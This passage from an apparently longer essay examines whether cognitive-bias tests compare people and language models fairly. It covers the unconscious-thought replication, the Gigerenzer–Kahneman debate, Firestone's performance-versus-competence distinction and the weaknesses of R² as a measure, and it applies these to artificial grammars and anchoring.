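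The human evidence behind the apartment task is much weaker. Dijksterhuis had found that distracted people chose better apartments than people who deliberated. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 399 students under the conditions that supporters of the effect considered most favourable. Each student made two choices, one after deliberating and one after doing a word-search puzzle, each time having first read 48 statements about four cars or apartments. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, not a significant difference. For first choices alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. That result was about eight times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had the effect predicted from six of the supporters' own experiments.

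Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 published results, including their own. Only 12 significantly favoured distraction, and four significantly favoured deliberation. The average advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the studies that found a significant advantage were small. Correcting for results that had probably gone unpublished reduced the average to 0.018. The exact figure is uncertain because the correction assumes that the missing results mirror the published ones, but the large experiment also suggests little or no advantage.

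Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between people and models to people's limited memory. But if deliberation does not harm people's choices either, there was no human failure to compare with the models' results. The task may also measure deliberation poorly. Students who could take as long as they liked spent an average of 23 seconds thinking, and Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that most had made up their minds while reading.

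The evidence for anchoring in people is much stronger. The first Many Labs project, a 2014 collaboration, repeated 13 published effects in 36 samples of participants. It included four anchoring questions, and all four produced large effects. A model that shows no anchoring on a sensitive test therefore differs from people.

### Is the answer an error?

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this research do not violate probability theory, partly because, on some views of probability, only repeated events have probabilities. Linda either is a bank teller or is not, so on those views nobody can get the probability wrong. He also argued that textbook norms ignore the content of a question and the conventions of conversation. Someone who sees "bank teller" listed next to "bank teller and active feminist" may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.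 Statisticians also disagree about the right answer to some of the problems.

Gigerenzer later developed this into a theory of ecological rationality, in which the test of a mental shortcut is how well it works in the environment where people use it. Many biases look useful by that test. He also accuses researchers of finding biases where there are none, for instance by mistaking random error for systematic error. Unsigned bias scores can lead to the same mistake with models because they count random variation as bias.

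In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and ignored critical evidence. They pointed out that people also make large, systematic errors when judging frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) answered that they had misstated his claim. He argued that their norms were too narrow and their heuristics so vague that they "explain everything and nothing".

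The evidence on frequencies is a good answer to the objection about single events, because a count can be wrong on any theory of probability, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about conversation. That objection applies to language models too, since they learned from text in which people follow conversational conventions. A better test would be to ask a model how many of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, whether or not they are feminists, and how many are both bank tellers and feminists. If the second number is higher, the answer is wrong even if both objections are correct.

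Ecological rationality is harder to apply to a model because it is unclear which environment to judge it in. Leaning towards a number in the question may help a model predict text, where such numbers are often informative. The same tendency would mislead a user whose number was random. Anyone who calls the tendency rational or irrational has to say whether they mean for predicting text or for answering users.

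Some comparisons are valid whichever side of the dispute is right. If most people choose the feminist bank teller and a model does too, their answers match whether or not the choice is a mistake. The dispute matters when a researcher concludes that the model reasons badly, or that a newer model has improved because it agrees with people less.

### Are the conditions comparable?

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). When psychologists show babies an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Babies still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, so judging them by how they handle toys would underestimate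 what they know.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot produce human speech sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar. That is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their inability to speak is.

Firestone describes three ways of making comparisons with machines fairer, with examples from image recognition.

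| Change to the test | Apparent difference | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine a human limit | Alterations too small for people to see made machines mislabel pictures | When machines viewed pictures through a simulated retina, the alterations that fooled them also made a cat look like a dog to people |
| Give people a machine's limit | Machines gave meaningless patterns labels such as "crossword puzzle" | People who had to choose from the machines' labels agreed with the machines more often than chance |
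| Give each a suitable version of the task | People's accuracy collapsed when a fragment of a picture became slightly too small, while machines' declined gradually | With fragments selected for machines, their accuracy collapsed too |

Nine networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone considers this a real difference between people and networks, because none of the three changes seemed likely to remove it.

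Comparisons between people and language models have had similar problems with unequal conditions. One study found that people handled difficult nested sentences better than models did. A sentence of this general kind is "The keys that the guard by the doors carries are heavy", where "carries" has to agree with "guard" and "are" with "keys". In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe how Lampinen re-examined that result in 2024. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

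The new result shows that the original comparison did not establish a human advantage. It is weaker evidence that models and people are equally good at the task, because a few examples in a prompt may not help a model to the same degree that a training session helps a person. A model can learn a pattern from a few examples very quickly.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn about limits on computation. They compare answering directly to mental arithmetic and chain of thought to having pen and paper. They illustrate this with an experimental model that can reason for longer internally without writing anything. The model had to decide what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. A biased answer from a model with no room to reason may likewise show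 only what the model does under that limit. People who take a written test can think silently before they answer, so neither direct answering nor a long chain of thought exactly matches their situation.

If every failure could be blamed on the test, no result would count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf blame a test's extra demand only when it lowers performance and is separate from the ability being studied. They discuss models that solved analogies between strings of letters but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others blamed the need to count positions in the new alphabet, which models did poorly without a tool. If counting was the main obstacle, a model that is given the positions should solve the analogies.

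Sometimes there are no human results to compare with. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning from 100 published papers. On the eleven experiments that came with accuracy figures, people were right 79% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Without the human figure, the model's score might look like a failure of common sense.

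Wu and colleagues matched the conditions by writing each experiment once in a standard format. Their software generates both the web page for people and the prompt for models from that description, so the instructions, materials and answer options correspond closely. Matching the conditions takes work because papers often omit details. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reconstructs experiments from published papers. Twelve researchers each tried it on a study they knew, and together they had to review 98 details the tool flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory, about eight per study.

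### Does the test measure the same thing in a model?

Even when people and models are tested under the same conditions, a task may not measure the bias it is meant to measure. Liu, Shang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's simulated answers depended on its assigned persona, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format. If a measured bias disappears when the model answers in free text instead of choosing a letter, the original score partly measured how the model handles lettered options.

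The software around a model also matters. In tests based on transcripts, such as those in Psych-201, the model continues from the person's earlier choices at every step, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own. In *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let agents make their own choices in 25 psychological tasks, including gambling and bargaining. They gave the same models five kinds of memory, from none to a full record of the session.

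How closely the agents resembled people depended on both the task and the memory. Adding memory increased the resemblance, but mainly by making the agents' choices more predictable rather than more human. Cao and colleagues used neural networks trained on human behaviour to score choices in situations that no person had reached, so the scores are only as accurate as the networks' predictions of what people would have done. Still, the result is a reason to attribute a bias to a model together with its set-up, not to the model alone.

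It is also a mistake to treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from many people. If 72% of students choose the programme that saves 200 people for certain, the percentage shows how a group divided, whereas the same percentage from 100 runs of one model shows how consistently that model answers. More runs would measure that consistency more precisely without adding participants.

Wu and colleagues found that a model's answers varied very little when it was asked the same question repeatedly, so to compare the spread of answers with people's, they asked each model to state a distribution over the options. This may change what the test measures, because a model could describe how people's answers vary using what it learned from text about people, even if its own answer never varies.

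Their main measure is instead R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's in each experiment. The best of 50 models reached 0.59 on text experiments, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. When they compared one half of the human participants with the other, R² was 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. They also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people. The new human averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so noisy human data cannot explain most of the gap.

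R² has a weakness as a measure of bias, though, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. Suppose people rate three items 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates the same items 80, 50 and 20. The correlation is −1, so the model gets a perfect R² of 1 even though it reverses the human pattern. The comparison of distributions would reveal this reversal. Constant differences don't affect the correlation either, so a model that rated every item 15 points higher than people did would also score 1.

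Within a single topic, the same model could match people almost perfectly on one experiment and hardly at all on another, sometimes in the same paper. A label such as "causal reasoning" may therefore cover tasks that have little in common for a model. The same could be true of "framing", on which the test batteries disagreed sharply. Researchers could check this by giving many models several tests of the same bias. If the tests measure one tendency, models that score high on one should generally score high on the others.

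How much these doubts matter depends on the claim. Liu, Shang and colleagues distinguish studies that use models as stand-ins for people from studies of AI behaviour itself. Models are useful as stand-ins only if researchers have shown that their answers correspond to people's. But if the question is how an AI system will behave when someone uses it to set a budget, a 16-point shift matters whether or not it is what psychologists call anchoring.

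### The four questions applied to artificial grammars

The human evidence is fairly thin. Fallshore and Schooler analysed results from only 21 students, and Liu and colleagues note that some studies found no harm from telling people to look for rules. A large replication like the one for faces would make the comparison much more meaningful.

Wrong answers are easier to identify here, because the hidden grammar determines which strings are valid. But the 15 examples in the prompt would fit many other grammars, so a model can reject a valid string without contradicting them. The answer key cannot explain why accuracy fell with chain of thought, however, because it was the same in both conditions.

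People and models did the task under conditions too different for a direct comparison of their losses in accuracy. Comparing each model's accuracy with and without chain of thought is much fairer. GPT-4o's high accuracy when it answered directly shows that it could distinguish most valid strings from invalid ones. In Firestone's terms, its much lower accuracy with chain of thought was a failure of performance, not a lack of competence.

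It is least clear whether the task measures the same thing in models as in people. A correct direct answer does not show that a model has learned the grammar implicitly, because answering directly gives the model no room to explain its answer.

The result therefore shows that most of the 2024 models in the study judged new strings less accurately when prompted to reason in writing first. It does not establish that putting rules into words interferes with implicit learning in models as it may in people.

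### The four questions applied to anchoring

The human effect is the strongest part of the comparison for anchoring. Whether shifting an estimate toward the anchor is an error depends on where the anchor came from, as with the library vignette.

The conditions are also easier to match, because a person and a model can read the same short question with no training and nothing to memorise. Comparing the size of the effect still requires care. Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave estimates 20 points apart, and Kraishan's models shifted by about 16 points, which looks like close agreement. But the 20 points separate people who saw a 10 from people who saw a 65, a distance of 55 points between the anchors:

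20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The models' 16 points are the difference between their answers with an anchor and answers without one. To find out whether models anchor more or less than people, researchers would have to give both the same vignettes with the same anchors.

Kraishan's result supports the claim that, on five closely related items, seven models' choices moved towards a number mentioned in the question. Researchers could say that irrelevant numbers bias those models' judgments if the same happened across many differently written items, with numbers described as random in the prompt.

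Neither result would show that models start from the number and adjust too little, which was Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for people. Their test of that explanation asked people to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which a current model could recall or calculate. A version for models would need to use products too large for the model to calculate without writing out the steps, and compare its direct estimates when the same numbers appear in ascending and descending order.
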